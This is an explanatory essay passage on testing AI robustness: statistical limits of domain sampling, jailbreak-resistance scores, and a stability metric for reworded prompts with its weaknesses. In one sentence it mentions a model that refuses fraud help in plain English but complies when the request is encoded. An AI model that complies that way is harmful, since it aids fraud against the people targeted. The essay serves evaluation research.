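The objection has a statistical side too. Suppose a tester drew 15 domains at random from all those in which people will use a model, and the model passed in every one. The tester could be 95% confident only that the model would fail in no more than about 18% of domains. To lower that limit to 5%, the model would have to pass in 59 randomly chosen domains without a failure. Real benchmarks have few datasets, researchers do not choose them at random, and developers can tune a model to a published list.

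The best reply is to make a narrower claim. The provider of a hiring tool has to show that it works on the kinds of job applications employers will receive, not on all text, and can keep checking samples after release. CSET similarly advises standard-setters against a single test of reliability and suggests that they decide which aspects matter most for each use. This reply works well for high-risk systems under the AI Act, because they have a stated purpose, but it helps much less with a general chatbot, whose users can ask about anything. Running many tests on such a model can reveal weaknesses, but passing them is limited evidence that none remain.

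### Accuracy and harm

Even perfect accuracy in every domain would not make a system trustworthy. A model that writes persuasive text equally well in every style is also more useful to a fraudster. Accuracy tests also do not reveal a developer's or a user's intentions.

In the scores from Deniz and colleagues, models that are nearly equal on one property can differ widely on another. Grok 3 and Claude 4.5 scored 89.6 and 88.1 for out-of-distribution robustness, but 47.4 and 98.5 for resisting jailbreaks. Privacy was only weakly related to most of the other properties, with an average absolute correlation of 0.13.

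This is a good reason not to treat robustness as a summary of trustworthiness, and neither Article 15 nor the trust benchmarks do, since both list it beside other requirements. Steadiness also matters for those other requirements. A model that refuses to help with fraud in plain English but agrees when the request is in code has a safety rule that does not generalise. Kumar and Mishra cover such cases by including safety in intended behaviour. Under their definition, a robustness test has to specify which behaviour should remain steady, and accuracy is only one option.

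### Generalisation as stability

A more basic disagreement is whether accuracy is the right quantity to measure. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) defines generalisation as the ability to produce consistent outputs for different wordings of the same request.

Average accuracy can hide instability. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two wordings and gets 80 right each time. It may have got 60 right in both wordings, 20 right only in the first and 20 right only in the second. Rephrasing would then change whether the user got a right answer on 40 of the 100 questions, even though the average stayed the same.

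Their measure works in four steps:

1. The model answers an original prompt.
2. It answers altered versions with the same meaning. Some are more or less polite, some contain odd spacing, punctuation or capitals, and others are longer, shorter or phrased as an instruction instead of a question.
3. For each altered version *v*, the researchers calculate the change Δᵥ in some feature of the model's behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 is the largest change they allow for.
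4. They combine the changes for the *V* versions into one score for the prompt.

s = √( (1/V) · Σᵥ Δᵥ² )

Squaring prevents increases and decreases from cancelling out. A score of 0 means that no version changed the feature at all.

One feature is the wording of the answer, compared using BLEU, a measure of shared runs of words. If four altered prompts produce answers with overlaps of 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 with the original answer, the changes are 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, and the score is about 0.41. Other features are the answer's meaning, the model's confidence, its internal activity, and "mirroring", where an answer copies traits of the prompt such as its length or noise. Meaning is compared using BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the texts.

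Omar and colleagues tested eleven models on six datasets, most of them factual questions, with 16 prompts from each. Lower scores mean more stable behaviour. These are the scores for the three commercial models and one small open model, Qwen3.5-9B:

| Model | Wording | Meaning | Mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.414 | 0.056 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.312 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.505 | 0.120 | 0.061 |
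| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.520 | 0.080 | 0.441 |

No model was the most stable in every respect. Gemini's wording changed least, but GPT-5.4's outputs were the most stable in meaning. Qwen3.5-9B's outputs were more stable in meaning than Gemini's or Claude's, but they mirrored the prompt far more. Newer models were not always more stable. Gemma 4 E4B was less stable in meaning (0.178) than two older Gemma models (0.097 and 0.084). In the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, the larger of two related models was about as unstable as the smaller one, or more unstable, on most features.

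Model rankings also depended on the dataset. Claude's answers were more stable in meaning than Gemini's on SimpleQA Verified (0.068 against 0.095) but less stable on Natural Questions (0.188 against 0.112).

With 16 prompts per dataset, many of these differences are uncertain. Gemini's wording score on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, is 0.283, with a standard deviation of 0.30 across prompts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.44, which includes Gemini's scores on all five other datasets. The reversal between Claude and Gemini is less likely to be due to chance, but it is one of many possible comparisons. Omar and colleagues say 16 prompts are enough to measure typical instability, but accept that rare or extreme failures may need larger samples. All the prompts are in English.

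Omar and colleagues call a model unstable if its score is significantly above 0.05. This threshold is very strict for wording because it corresponds to a BLEU overlap of about 0.95, and two good paragraph-length answers to the same question will usually overlap less than that. The finding that every model had unstable wording is therefore weak evidence about whether the answers were good. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that wording scores may reflect harmless paraphrasing, which is why they also measure meaning.

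A more serious limit is that the measure does not check whether an answer is correct. A model that gives the same false answer to every wording of a question scores 0, the best possible result, while a model that gives the right answer in different words each time scores worse. A model can also be perfectly stable on these questions and fail on legal contracts, because rewording a question does not test how the model handles an unfamiliar subject.

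The paper concludes that high benchmark performance is "necessary but not sufficient", which is more moderate than its title, where stability is presented as an alternative to accuracy. On that reading, the two measures can be used together. A tester could ask each question in several wordings and count it as correct only if the model gets every version right. In the example with 100 questions, this would give a score of 60% instead of 80%. The model would get no credit for repeating the same false answer and would not be penalised for rephrasing a correct one.
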